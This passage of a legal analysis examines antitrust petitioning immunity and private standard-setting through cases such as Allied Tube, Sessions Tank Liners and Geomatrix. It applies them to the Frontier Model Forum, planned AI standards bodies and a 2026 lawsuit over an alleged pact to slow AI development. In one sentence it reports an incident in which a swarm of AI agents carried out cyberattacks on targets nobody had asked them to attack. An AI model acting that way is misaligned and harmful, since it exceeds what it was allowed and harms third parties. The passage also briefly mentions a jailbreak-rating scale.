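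He also feared that companies would stop taking part. The people who best understand a product are usually those who design, make and sell it, and a safety code is bound to exclude some products. If Allied had recruited nobody and had persuaded the members in good faith that plastic was dangerous, White wrote, it would have done Carlon the same damage and might have faced the same lawsuit, with a jury deciding a technical question about fire. He considered the sham exception a sufficient check on flagrant abuse, and preferred the reasoning of the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, in a similar case about a fire code. Shortly afterwards, in *Sessions Tank Liners, Inc. v. Joor Manufacturing, Inc.* (1988), the Supreme Court vacated that decision and told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider it in light of *Allied Tube*.

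The majority replied that White had misread the rule, which denies immunity to companies that exercise decision-making authority, not to those that merely try to persuade an independent decision-maker. A company can still present accurate scientific evidence to a nonpartisan standard-setting body or take its case directly to state and local governments. Brennan also objected that White had distorted the word "sham". The sham exception covers people who do not really want the government to act, and Allied plainly did. He added that White had offered no workable way to distinguish Allied's conduct from the price agreement in White's example.

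This answers White's worry about a company that only argues. It is less convincing for a company whose engineer argues honestly and then votes, as engineers on many technical committees do. The rule covers that company, which would have to defend its vote under the rule of reason. But White probably overstated the danger. The Supreme Court had applied antitrust law to private standards bodies in 1961 and again in 1982, yet the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission counted more than 420 such organisations and some 32,000 standards by the mid-1980s, so the risk of a lawsuit evidently had not kept the experts away.

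### How the rule applies to the Frontier Model Forum

The closest AI counterpart to the Association is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading developers founded in 2023. Its *Membership* page from mid-2025 lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. To join, a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the models' risks, have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release, and commit to supporting the Forum financially for at least three years.

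The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists identifying best practices and supporting standards development as one of its three core tasks. Members fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives make up the operating board that oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. In *Our purpose*, a statement from the Forum's founding, the companies promised an advisory board with a range of backgrounds and perspectives. The Forum's current account of its governance doesn't mention an advisory board.

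The Forum's members clearly have an economic interest. They compete to sell models or access to them, and a standard that makes a smaller developer look unsafe could win them that developer's customers. They may also sincerely want to prevent catastrophes, but Allied had no immunity even though the jury accepted that it was partly sincere. The Forum is also a private association of market participants. Its non-profit status makes no difference, since the fire association was a non-profit too. The three state laws mention "industry-consensus best practices" but name no standard-setting body, so they do not give the Forum official authority.

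Decision-making authority is a harder condition to assess. The Forum's public description of its governance contains no rule on who approves a technical report. If the operating board approves it, the members exercise authority just as the steel group did. If the staff decide after consulting the members, a member could argue that it only offered advice. A court might doubt the staff's independence, since they answer to a board of members and depend on members' fees. Some evidence also suggests that the companies write the documents themselves. In November 2026 the Forum proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks, ways of getting round a model's safeguards. In a statement the Forum published, Anthropic's head of public affairs thanked the "security experts across member companies who put this together".

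In one respect the Forum is more exposed than the fire association. The steel companies had to recruit 230 people because the voters also included insurers, firefighters and officials with no stake in steel. Representatives of large AI developers already fill the Forum's board, so the developers would not need to pack a meeting. That is closer to a steel makers' veto, which Allied's lawyer admitted would defeat immunity. Carlon also got a hearing before a technical panel, a vote of the membership and an appeal, while a start-up that cannot meet the Forum's admission criteria has no seat or vote on its board.

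The documents must also amount to a product standard. The Frontier Model Forum's explanation of red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, is hardly a standard. Its 2025 report on risk categories and thresholds for safety frameworks is a closer case, particularly if it leads buyers to treat models above a threshold as unacceptable without certain safeguards. The jailbreak scale could also qualify. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale grades a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. The scale rates flaws and does not approve or reject models, but customers could use the ratings to decide which models to buy.

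The last condition is that the standard has an effect in the marketplace. The Electrical Code had one because laboratories, insurers and contractors followed it without waiting for a law. A Forum document would have a similar effect if a hospital refused to buy from any developer that did not use the Forum's tests, or if an insurer charged that developer more. If nobody outside the Forum relies on a document, it causes no marketplace harm and this part of *Allied Tube* does not apply.

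Some of the Forum's work falls outside the rule. In September 2025 it sent the *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* to the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was preparing a standard on AI testing. In March 2026 it sent the *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both letters are direct requests to government, and *California Motor Transport* protects them even if the Forum hoped to burden smaller rivals. The Forum says it "does not engage in lobbying", but petitioning immunity does not depend on that label. The statement might hurt its members if they claimed that their private standard-setting was an indirect form of lobbying. The antitrust agencies used the fire association's lack of lobbying against Allied in the same way.

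Two newer projects differ from the Forum in who makes the decisions. *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), invited government, academia and civil society, as well as industry, to help write a framework for frontier AI risks. An ANSI-accredited committee is running that work, with Meserole's public support. Wider participation makes it harder for a few developers to control the result, but any developer with a vote would still be an interested party exercising authority, as Allied was.

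Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body, which OpenAI confirmed in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they intended to launch it without government oversight by early 2027. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the White House. Without federal oversight, the new body would have no more official authority than the fire association had.

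### Losing immunity is not losing the case

The Supreme Court ruled only on immunity, not on whether Allied had violated the Sherman Act. It had agreed to consider the second question but then withdrew it. A defendant without immunity must answer the antitrust claim like any other business, but it may well win.

Suppose insurers start using the jailbreak scale and charge a start-up more as a result, and the start-up sues the Forum's members. It would first have to prove that the members agreed on the scale, which should be easy if their experts wrote it together. It would then have to show substantial harm to competition, such as higher prices or fewer models for customers to choose from, and not just its own lost sales. The members could reply that the scale helps customers compare risks and security teams fix the worst flaws first. The start-up would need to show that they could have achieved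 these benefits in a less restrictive way, perhaps by leaving out a criterion that penalised small developers without measuring danger. Evidence that the scale was accurate would greatly help the members. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission told the Second Circuit that giving a standards body accurate information about a competitor's safety problems would generally be lawful.

How the members reached their decision would also matter. Allied had a real safety concern but lost before the jury because it relied on silent recruits instead of arguing the evidence. Developers would be in a much better position if they published their data, let smaller companies comment and gave reasons for rejecting objections. Agreeing to enforce the standard as well as write it, for example by refusing to deal with anyone who ignored it, would weaken their position. Brennan noted that courts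 examine joint enforcement more strictly than mere agreement on a standard. The planned Standards Authority could face that stricter review if it used its certification of auditors to keep competitors out, but its founders have not yet said what enforcement powers it would have.

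## Is the harm done by the private standard or by the law that adopts it?

A company shut out by a private standard can lose sales because some customers follow the standard by choice and others must follow it once a government makes it law. *Allied Tube* concerned only customers who followed the code by choice, so the Supreme Court did not decide whether a company that corrupts a private standard-setting process must also pay damages for the sales its rival loses because officials adopt the resulting standard. *Pennington* had barred damages for a government wage order, but nobody in that case accused the coal companies of corrupting a private body that the government trusted.

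Three federal appeals courts have since refused damages for harm caused by government action. They have been less clear about plaintiffs harmed by both the government action and the private standard itself, as a small AI developer probably would be.

### The fire code and the leaking tanks

Joor Manufacturing made steel tanks for storing petrol and other hazardous liquids underground. Its competitor Sessions Tank Liners repaired leaking tanks by cutting them open, coating the inside with epoxy and resealing them. Lining a tank cost about as much as buying a new one, but the owner avoided paying to dig out the old tank and could reopen the business sooner. In most places Sessions needed a permit from the local fire chief, and until 1981 it got them easily.

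The Western Fire Chiefs Association, a private non-profit body, published a model fire code that many local governments enacted. Only public officials could vote on the final text, but industry representatives could vote in the subcommittees that drafted it. Joor's president, Howard Robbins, volunteered for one of these subcommittees in December 1979. It was supposed to align the code's rules on flammable liquids with the National Fire Protection Association's rules, which did not mention tank lining.

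The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Sessions Tank Liners, Inc. v. Joor Mfg., Inc* (1991) describes what Robbins did there. Before the subcommittee's last meeting, on 17 March 1981, he sent members a letter arguing that lining could not restore a weakened tank. The letter did not mention that fairly simple tests could show whether a tank was weak. Sessions did not get a copy, and at the meeting its representatives gave a short presentation and left. Robbins then told the members that lining would "void" a tank's safety label from Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation, and expose the fire chiefs to liability. He knew this was false. The label certifies a tank only as it leaves the factory. The members knew he sold tanks but regarded him as their technical expert. About an hour after the subject first came up, they voted unanimously to require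 the removal of leaking tanks.

The ban was one provision in a hundred-page revision, which a committee of fire officials and then the full association approved with little or no discussion. Robbins had already begun writing to fire officials and to the American Petroleum Institute, whose members were both companies' largest customers. Many fire chiefs refused permits even before the association's final vote in August 1981. Sessions's business had grown since 1973 but now fell sharply, and it did not recover even after California passed laws in 1982 and 1983 allowing tank lining under certain conditions.

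### The trial judge's "intervening cause" test

Joor argued that it had only persuaded the disinterested fire officials who made the final decision. Judge Pfaelzer, who tried the case without a jury, rejected this argument by borrowing the active-supervision requirement from state-action immunity. The fire chiefs had the power to review the ban but did not do so. She concluded that Joor had in practice set the standard itself and had no immunity for the standard's effect in the marketplace. The appeals court later reversed her judgment on another ground, so her reasoning has little authority. It is still a warning to any association that gives a neutral board the last vote but expects the board to approve whatever the companies' experts send it.

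She gave little weight to Joor's claim that the ban promoted safety. She thought courts usually ignore safety under the rule of reason, though she acknowledged in a note that *Allied Tube* had mentioned the competitive benefits of safety standards. In any case, the association could have protected the public by allowing lining only in tanks that passed a strength test.

Joor's best argument was that governments had caused the loss, not it. Judge Pfaelzer considered local laws and permit refusals separately. Neither side had shown which local governments enacted the ban or when, and the slump began before any of them could have enacted it. She found that Sessions had established "independent marketplace harm" from the stigma the vote had attached to tank lining.

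The permit refusals were harder, because the evidence clearly showed that fire chiefs had made them. Courts often treat an official decision as an "intervening cause", which breaks the link between a company's lobbying and its rival's loss. Judge Pfaelzer gave three reasons for this: judges should not second-guess better-informed officials, they should avoid trying to work out whose influence produced an official decision, and citizens must be free to give the government information. If none of these reasons applied, she thought, the official's decision should not protect the company that brought it about. Here the fire chiefs had relied on what they believed was a neutral body's objective conclusion, and Robbins knew that it was not.

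She found support in *City of Long Beach v. Standard Oil* (1989). Long Beach accused six oil companies of conspiring to hold down the price of crude from a field the city owned, and the companies blamed federal price ceilings. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the ceilings would not protect the companies if the government had based them on the conspirators' prices and would otherwise have set them higher. To apply that ruling, a court has to work out what the government would have done without the conspiracy.

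Judge Pfaelzer awarded Sessions $1,160,606 in lost profits, which trebling raised to $3,481,818, plus $859,844 in attorney's fees. For most of the period, Sessions's expert estimated the lost profits by comparing Sessions's results with those of companies that applied the same epoxy in areas the fire code did not affect. Courts accept this "yardstick" method, and Joor offered no competing estimate. But the method measures the whole gap between Sessions and those companies, so it cannot separate the part caused by refused permits from the part caused by customers who stayed away for other reasons.

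### Why the appeals court would not ask what moved the fire chiefs

The Ninth Circuit reversed the judgment 2–1 in 1994. Judge Canby accepted that Robbins had lied, but held that Joor was immune because all the losses Sessions had proved came from officials' decisions. Sessions had not identified any customer who rejected tank lining because of the code in a place where officials still allowed lining. This, he wrote, took the case "entirely out of the realm of *Allied*".

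Canby's main reason was that courts should not try to determine why officials acted. To hold Joor liable for the refused permits, a judge would have to find that Joor's statements had caused the fire chiefs to refuse them. The Supreme Court had discouraged such inquiries in *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991), declining to create an exception even for officials who conspire with a private company. Canby added that disinterested officials, unlike competitors acting together, are politically and procedurally accountable to the people their decisions harm.

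He also thought the trial judge's test would leave the immunity with no effect. If a company were immune only when its lobbying had not caused the official decision, it would be protected only when its lobbying failed. This is a strong objection to a test based on causation alone, but it is less fair to Judge Pfaelzer, who had treated the wage order in *Pennington* as an ordinary case of immunity and wanted an exception only where her three reasons did not apply.

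The argument about reconstruction is better. The fire chiefs' reasons were unusually easy to trace, but a legislature may have a hundred members who voted for a bill for different reasons, and a court would have to guess how many would have voted against it if an industry association had behaved honestly.

The two courts also disagreed about whether Sessions had in fact been harmed by anything other than municipal action. Judge Pfaelzer found independent harm in the marketplace. Canby wrote that Sessions had "never proved" any injury except from municipal authorities. He cited the page on which Pfaelzer began to explain her finding, but he did not discuss it. Perhaps he thought the evidence too thin to support it. Robbins's letters to the petroleum institute show that he tried to put customers off, but not that any customer listened. A plaintiff in a similar case would be wise to offer evidence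 from the customers themselves.

Sessions could not recover the same money under state law either. The majority predicted that California's courts would reject a claim for interference with the company's business because it would also require a judge to examine the officials' motives. Under *Sessions*, corrupting the private process does not by itself make a company liable for what disinterested officials later do with the result. Whether a company forfeits its immunity by lying directly to officials is a separate dispute.

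### Law schools and the stigma of missing accreditation

The American Bar Association (ABA) accredits law schools, and most states let only graduates of ABA-accredited schools take the bar examination. Massachusetts has no such rule, and in 1990 its Board of Regents accredited the Massachusetts School of Law at Andover. The school applied for ABA accreditation in 1992, but the ABA refused. The school sued, alleging that the ABA's standards kept professors' salaries and tuition high and that it had lost prestige, students and fees because of the refusal.

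The trial court asked what harm the school had suffered and whether the government or a private party had proximately caused it. It attributed the exclusion of graduates from bar examinations to the states. It also held that the ABA was immune from liability for any resulting stigma to the school, since that injury was "incidental to the primary, protected injury" from the states' rules.

The Justice Department objected to the second holding in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, but took no position on the loss caused by state examination rules. It argued that the ABA could be immune from liability for the stigma only if it had been petitioning the government, which the ABA had not claimed when it asked for judgment. In the Department's view, the immunity covers the by-products of a campaign aimed at lawmakers, such as the truckers' lost goodwill in *Noerr*, but not every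 private decision that happens to influence a government.

The trial court had also held that the ABA's published opinions were protected speech. The Justice Department replied that competitors can restrain trade by publishing a standard designed to exclude a rival, just as they can in other ways. It agreed that good-faith accreditation is usually lawful because it gives consumers useful information.

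In *Massachusetts School of Law at Andover, Inc. v. American Bar Association* (1997), the Third Circuit ruled for the ABA. According to the Sixth Circuit's later summary, the Third Circuit attributed the exclusion of the school's graduates from bar examinations to the states and treated the ABA's opinion as protected petitioning.

The Department's distinction seems sounder. If a private body can call its ordinary standard-setting "petitioning" because states use the results, the rule in *Allied Tube* would cover very little. The stigma claim could also be tested in Massachusetts, where students who wanted to practise only in that state did not need a degree from an ABA-accredited school. If such students still avoided Andover because it lacked accreditation, other states' examination rules would not explain it well.

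The government can still sue an association that is not liable to a rival. The Justice Department brought its own case against the American Bar Association over some of its accreditation rules, and that case ended in June 1996 with a consent decree (a settlement that a court can enforce). The Department noted that government cases do not raise the question of a private plaintiff's injury.

### Septic systems in 37 states

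*Geomatrix* (2023) applied these decisions to a standard even more closely connected to government. NSF International, a private standard-setting body, publishes Standard 40 for household wastewater systems. At least 37 states have written it into their regulations, and others rely on it when approving products. State regulators sit on the committee that oversees it, alongside manufacturers, consumers and NSF staff.

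Geomatrix sold a system that treats wastewater in a sandy drain field, while many of its competitors used aerated tanks. It obtained certification in July 2014. In September 2017 an NSF employee circulated a paper suggesting that systems like Geomatrix's should move to a separate standard. Geomatrix alleged that competitors then dominated the committee's discussions, falsely accused such systems of clogging and proposed certifying them under Standard 240, which only one state had adopted. The company also alleged that state regulators lost confidence and became less willing to approve its product. In February 2018 it told NSF it would give up its certification because it did not know which states, if any, would allow the system.

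Much of the lawsuit failed on timing. Geomatrix objected to a proposed Standard 441 that might exclude its type of system, but the Sixth Circuit held that this claim was not ripe because NSF had not adopted the standard. The claim that NSF had devalued the existing certification was moot because Geomatrix no longer held one. The judges called that injury "self-inflicted". That left only the harm already done by the alleged disparagement and the alleged domination of the committee.

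An AI developer that sues over a draft testing standard nobody yet follows is probably suing too early. It may also lose the right to complain that a certification scheme has become worthless if it leaves the scheme in protest. However, the court accepted that a proposal can support a lawsuit if it is likely to inhibit competition, for example because buyers already act on the draft.

The judges corrected the trial court's procedure on immunity. They held that petitioning immunity does not affect a court's power to hear a case. It is a defence that a defendant can raise in a motion to dismiss for failure to state a claim. At that stage the judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they could amount to a violation. A defendant can therefore win before it has to hand over any internal documents, and a plaintiff has to explain in its first filing how the private standard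 hurt it.

Judge Griffin used the two questions from the law school case and added that, when injuries are mixed, a court must decide which harm is "principal" and which is "incidental". If the principal harm comes from government action, the defendants are immune. If it comes from private conduct, they can still win by showing that the conduct was incidental to a valid effort to influence the government.

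Geomatrix largely decided the matter in its own complaint, where it described certification as a step towards state approval and blamed its poor sales on regulators who withheld that approval. Griffin acknowledged that the alleged conspiracy had done some damage to the reputation of such systems, but considered this incidental. He wrote that the result might have been different if Geomatrix had not needed the regulators' approval and had suffered only from damage to the standard itself.

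The search for a principal harm is hard to reconcile with *Allied Tube*. Most states had adopted the electrical code, so the steel companies could have argued that government was the main obstacle to plastic conduit, yet they had no immunity for the marketplace harm. Griffin's other distinction is more convincing. The fire association had voted to exclude plastic conduit, while NSF had made no decision against Geomatrix, whose product was still eligible for certification.

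Judge Murphy agreed that the antitrust claims failed, but wrote separately about two claims under Michigan law, for fraud and for interference with Geomatrix's business. The majority dismissed both by extending petitioning immunity to them. Murphy read *Noerr* as a rule of antitrust law only and doubted that the Constitution protects knowing lies to officials. He would have dismissed the two claims on other grounds. If other judges adopt his view, a developer that cannot get antitrust damages for a new law might still sue under state law over lies that led to it. It would have to prove that the lies caused its loss, which is difficult when a legislature's vote came between the two.

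### The Justice Department and the veterinary schools

The federal government took up the issue of accreditation again in December 2025. That June, Lincoln Memorial University in Tennessee, which runs the country's largest veterinary school, had sued the American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA), the only accreditor of the roughly 34 accredited US veterinary colleges. The university alleged that the AVMA required research facilities and staff that smaller schools could not afford and did not need for training practising vets.

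Every state requires vets to graduate from an accredited school, and the federal government recognises the American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA) as an accreditor. dvm360's *US Department of Justice files statement of interest in LMU lawsuit* (2025) reports that the Justice Department argued that neither fact exempts the AVMA's standards from antitrust law. The Department warned that accreditors are often made up of market participants with a conflict of interest, and stressed the need for procedural safeguards. It took no position on Lincoln Memorial University's claims. Law360's *Lincoln Memorial University v. American Veterinary Medical Association* reports that the AVMA told the court in January 2026 that the government's concerns were irrelevant to the case.

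The Department's position is partly compatible with *Sessions*, because an association can be subject to antitrust law when it writes a standard even if it owes no damages for what states do with it. The university asked for an injunction and no money, so its case might have shown whether a court would order an accreditor to change its rules when state licensing laws cause most of the harm. *Geomatrix*, which binds federal trial courts in Tennessee, would have been a serious obstacle.

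Judge Thomas Varlan dismissed the case on 2 September 2026 without deciding any of this, according to dvm360's *Federal judge dismisses Lincoln Memorial University's antitrust lawsuit against the AVMA* (2026). The university was on probation, but the AVMA had made no final decision to revoke its accreditation, so he found the threatened injury too speculative. The university could sue again if it loses its accreditation.

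The federal agencies have also appealed to governments that rely on private standards. On 30 April 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department urged the Tennessee Supreme Court to rely less on the ABA when it regulates lawyers, according to Epstein Becker Green's *FTC and DOJ Respond to Supreme Court of Tennessee on Accreditation*. A developer that a statute excludes can likewise ask the legislature to change it. California's tank-lining laws show that this can work, although the change did not revive Sessions's business.

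### Dividing a $60 million loss

The figures in this example are invented. A small AI developer sells a model that drafts medical records. An association of its larger competitors, whose members vote on its standards, publishes a safety-testing protocol that the model fails. One state then passes a statute forbidding hospitals to use any model that has not passed the protocol's 2027 edition. Over two years the developer loses $60 million in profit:

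- $25 million from hospitals in that state
- $15 million because insurers in other states charge hospitals more if they use the model
- $20 million because corporate buyers in other states insist on the protocol in their contracts

Suppose the developer proves that its competitors agreed on the protocol and that the agreement unreasonably restrained trade. It then appears able to recover the $35 million loss linked to insurers and corporate buyers, which trebling would raise to $105 million. It cannot recover the $25 million loss linked to the statute, even if the association drafted the statute and the legislators copied the protocol word for word.

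However, the customer's location is only a rough guide to what caused the loss. Suppose hospitals in the state with the statute cancelled $4 million of business before anyone had proposed the bill, because they already followed the protocol. That $4 million is marketplace harm. Suppose also that $6 million of the corporate buyers' cancellations came from national hospital chains that use the same software everywhere and dropped the model because one state had banned it. The statute caused that loss, even though the chains' hospitals in other states could still use the model. The recoverable amount is then $33 million, or $99 million after trebling.

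| Source of the loss | Amount | Recoverable in principle? | Useful proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals in the state, once the statute applied | $21 million | No | None would help |
| Hospitals in the state, before anyone proposed the bill | $4 million | Yes | Dated cancellations that mention the protocol |
| Insurers in other states | $15 million | Yes | Pricing rules that penalise models failing the protocol |
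| Corporate buyers in other states that chose the protocol | $14 million | Yes | Contract terms and buyers' testimony |
| National chains reacting to the statute | $6 million | Probably not | Internal messages showing why they dropped the model |

The insurers' files could change the result by showing why an insurer raised its price. If it did so because the model failed the protocol, that supports the developer's claim. If it feared fines under the new statute, the government probably caused the loss. If it ran its own tests and found the model dangerous, the protocol may have caused no loss.

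The developer would also need a better comparison than the one in *Sessions*. Its expert could compare buyers that follow the protocol with similar buyers that do not, using only states without the statute. If both groups bought less because a competitor had released a better model, the expert would have to subtract that part of the decline. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California noted that courts are fairly tolerant of estimates once a plaintiff has proved that the violation caused some loss. The plaintiff must still trace the damages to that violation.

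The answer for the $21 million is less certain if the statute requires hospitals to follow the protocol "as revised". Suppose the model passed the 2027 edition and the association changed the test in 2028 to exclude it. The developer could argue that no legislator had approved the change, and Judge Pfaelzer's reasoning about unused powers of review would support that argument. But in *Sessions*, fire chiefs enforced the new code in places that had never enacted it, and the Ninth Circuit still treated their refusals as government action. The association would have a weaker argument if no official made any decision after the revision.

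The current laws in California, New York and Illinois do not make release depend on a private test, so a developer's losses would more likely come from insurers and buyers. Unlike Geomatrix, the developer would not need a regulator's approval before it could sell anything.

If a state passed a statute like the one in the example, the developer would have to decide whether to mention the $21 million in its complaint. A court that follows *Geomatrix* might treat the statute as the main source of the harm and dismiss the whole case, including the claim for the $33 million. It would probably be safer to claim only the marketplace harm, as the plastic conduit maker did, and to name the buyers and insurers who acted on the protocol without being legally required to.

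## Can rivals agree to act on a rule while they lobby for it?

Competitors may jointly ask a government for a rule, but petitioning immunity does not cover an agreement to follow that rule before it becomes law. Suppose three AI developers sign a letter urging Congress to require 60 days of safety testing before every release. The letter is immune, even if they hope the delay will hold back a faster rival. If they also promise each other to observe the 60 days while Congress decides, customers may wait up to two months longer for a new model, and no official has chosen that delay. A court would treat the promise like any other agreement between competitors. If Congress later passes the law, any harm after that comes from the government's decision, but the developers can still be liable for the months before.

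In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of making this kind of private agreement when their leaders publicly backed slower development. The main precedent is a 1990 decision about lawyers' fees.

### The lawyers who refused new cases

In the early 1980s, the District of Columbia paid private lawyers to defend people who could not afford a lawyer. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990), about 100 "regulars" handled most of these appointments and earned almost all their income from them. A cap linked to federal rates limited their pay to $30 an hour in court and $20 out of court. In 1982 their association and other bar groups began lobbying for at least $35 an hour. Everyone seemed to support a bill to raise the rates, but it did not pass. In August 1983 the mayor told the association's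 officers that he sympathised but had no money for an increase.

About 100 of the lawyers then met on 11 August and resolved to refuse new cases from 6 September unless the city had raised their fees by law, and most signed a petition saying so. About 90% of the regulars did refuse new cases, and the public defender's office was soon overwhelmed. Within ten days, the main figures in the city's criminal justice system thought it was close to collapse. The mayor offered an immediate raise to $35 and promised to support a larger increase later. The council passed the $35 rate unanimously on 20 September, and the lawyers began taking cases again the next day.

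The FTC charged the association and four of its officers with fixing prices and conducting a boycott. An administrative law judge found the facts proved and rejected every defence, but wanted to dismiss the complaint because city officials thought the higher fees had done good. The Commission disagreed. It calculated that the boycott would cost the city another $4 million to $5 million a year, and it ordered the lawyers not to start another one. A federal appeals court set the order aside. Because the boycott also carried a political message, the court required the FTC to prove that the lawyers had significant market power.

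The Supreme Court sided with the FTC. Justice John Paul Stevens was willing to assume that the old fees were unreasonably low, that higher fees had bought better legal representation, and that the city would not have raised them without the boycott. These assumptions did not help the lawyers, because courts do not consider whether a fixed price is fair. The lawyers had competed with each other for appointments and had agreed to accept none until the fees rose.

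All nine justices rejected the claim to petitioning immunity. Stevens wrote that the restraint on the truckers in *Noerr* was the intended consequence of a law, while the lawyers' boycott was the means of getting one. The boycott would have done the same harm while it lasted even if the council had never acted, and the law the council passed ended the restraint. The lawyers' publicity and their lobbying of city officials were "fully protected", and the FTC's order prohibited only their joint refusal to work.

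The lawyers also relied on *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982), in which the Court protected a boycott of white merchants by black citizens in Mississippi. Stevens replied that those boycotters wanted equal treatment, not special advantage for themselves, while the lawyers wanted a pay rise, however altruistic their other motives. Six justices also held that the FTC did not have to prove market power. They reasoned that every boycott communicates at least the demand its target must meet, so an exception for boycotts with a message would leave little of the per se rule.

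### From court appointments to model releases

A joint refusal to release new models until Congress passes a safety law would closely resemble the lawyers' boycott. A quieter agreement to release them more slowly in the meantime would put less pressure on anyone, but it would equally be a restraint that no government had imposed. In *Allied Tube*, the Court warned against letting firms claim immunity for output limits "intended to dramatize the plight of their industry and spur legislative action". Stevens repeated this passage in the lawyers' case, though it describes an AI slowdown more closely than it described their boycott.

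| What the developers do | Is there an agreement between rivals? | Are they immune? |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a joint letter asking for a 60-day testing rule | Yes, but only to lobby | Yes |
| Each decide alone to test for 60 days, and lobby for the rule | No | They do not need immunity under section 1, which requires an agreement |
| Promise one another to test for 60 days until the law passes | Yes | Not for the promise |
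| Jointly refuse to release models until the law passes | Yes | Not for the refusal |

*What Encompasses Petitioning?*, a handbook chapter on the doctrine, makes the same distinction. It treats competitors' joint petitions as generally protected but gives the lawyers' boycott as an example of a genuine effort to influence government that was not protected.

AI developers could argue that, unlike the lawyers, they would be giving up sales to prevent a catastrophe, not holding out for more money. That might affect how a judge sees the case, but it probably would not restore immunity. The boycotters in *Claiborne Hardware* were customers who could not profit from reduced competition, but a developer can. Slower development may cost less, and the leading company has less reason to fear being overtaken.

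### The call to "pace the frontier"

Most of the events behind the subscribers' lawsuit took place on 12 September 2026. That day, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had made progress much faster since the summer. His second was that, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

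Amodei proposed three steps. First, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and he asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He acknowledged that some forms of this coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Third, democratic and authoritarian governments would coordinate with each other.

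OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk backed the Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI development the same day, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it. But it was unclear how far the companies would go in imposing new limits or safety checks, according to *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (The Business Times, 2026).

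Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies behind these products in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports their claim that the companies agreed, mainly on 12 September, to coordinate a slowdown that will make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs argue that an agreement among the main rivals to progress more slowly than they would under competition is anticompetitive in itself.

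*Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege the coordination began months before September. But *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint built from the companies' public statements. The plaintiffs accuse the companies of openly agreeing to "pace the frontier" (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*).

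The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or any agency for AI regulation, or to their requesting an antitrust exemption. This concession is sensible because *Noerr* would almost certainly defeat a claim based on either request. It also lets the plaintiffs present the case as a challenge to a private agreement the companies made while petitioning, like the wage agreement in *Pennington*. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said he was worried about leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between large companies.

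The four companies did not immediately comment. News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no ruling in the case and no petitioning-immunity defence.

### Advocacy, opinion or commitment?

Immunity may matter less in this case than whether the companies agreed to anything. If they made no agreement, they can defeat a section 1 claim without immunity. *Trial Lawyers* suggests that immunity will not protect them if they did promise each other to slow down.

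Companies can make an agreement without signing a document, and they can do so in public. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. No direct evidence showed that the distributors had discussed the request among themselves, but they changed their terms much as he had asked. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy because each distributor knew that the plan invited joint action and took part anyway.

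The subscribers could describe 12 September in the same way. Amodei published a plan that required competitors to act together, and three of them publicly welcomed it within hours. The subscribers could also cite an earlier essay in which the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, wrote that Anthropic expected to slow or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" and others could verify it. An offer that depends on what competitors do looks more like the start of a bargain than a policy a company adopts on its own.

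The companies have a good answer. The film distributors changed what they did, while a chief executive who writes that a proposal is right has so far changed nothing. Amodei's second step was a plan for future coordination, and he thought some of it would need the government's help. Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, a mid-November commentary, that "no one knows" what pacing means or how to put it into practice. If so, it is hard to say what the companies had promised each other two months earlier. A price-fixing agreement can be vague about the exact price, but a court would still want to know what Google had committed to do or not do.

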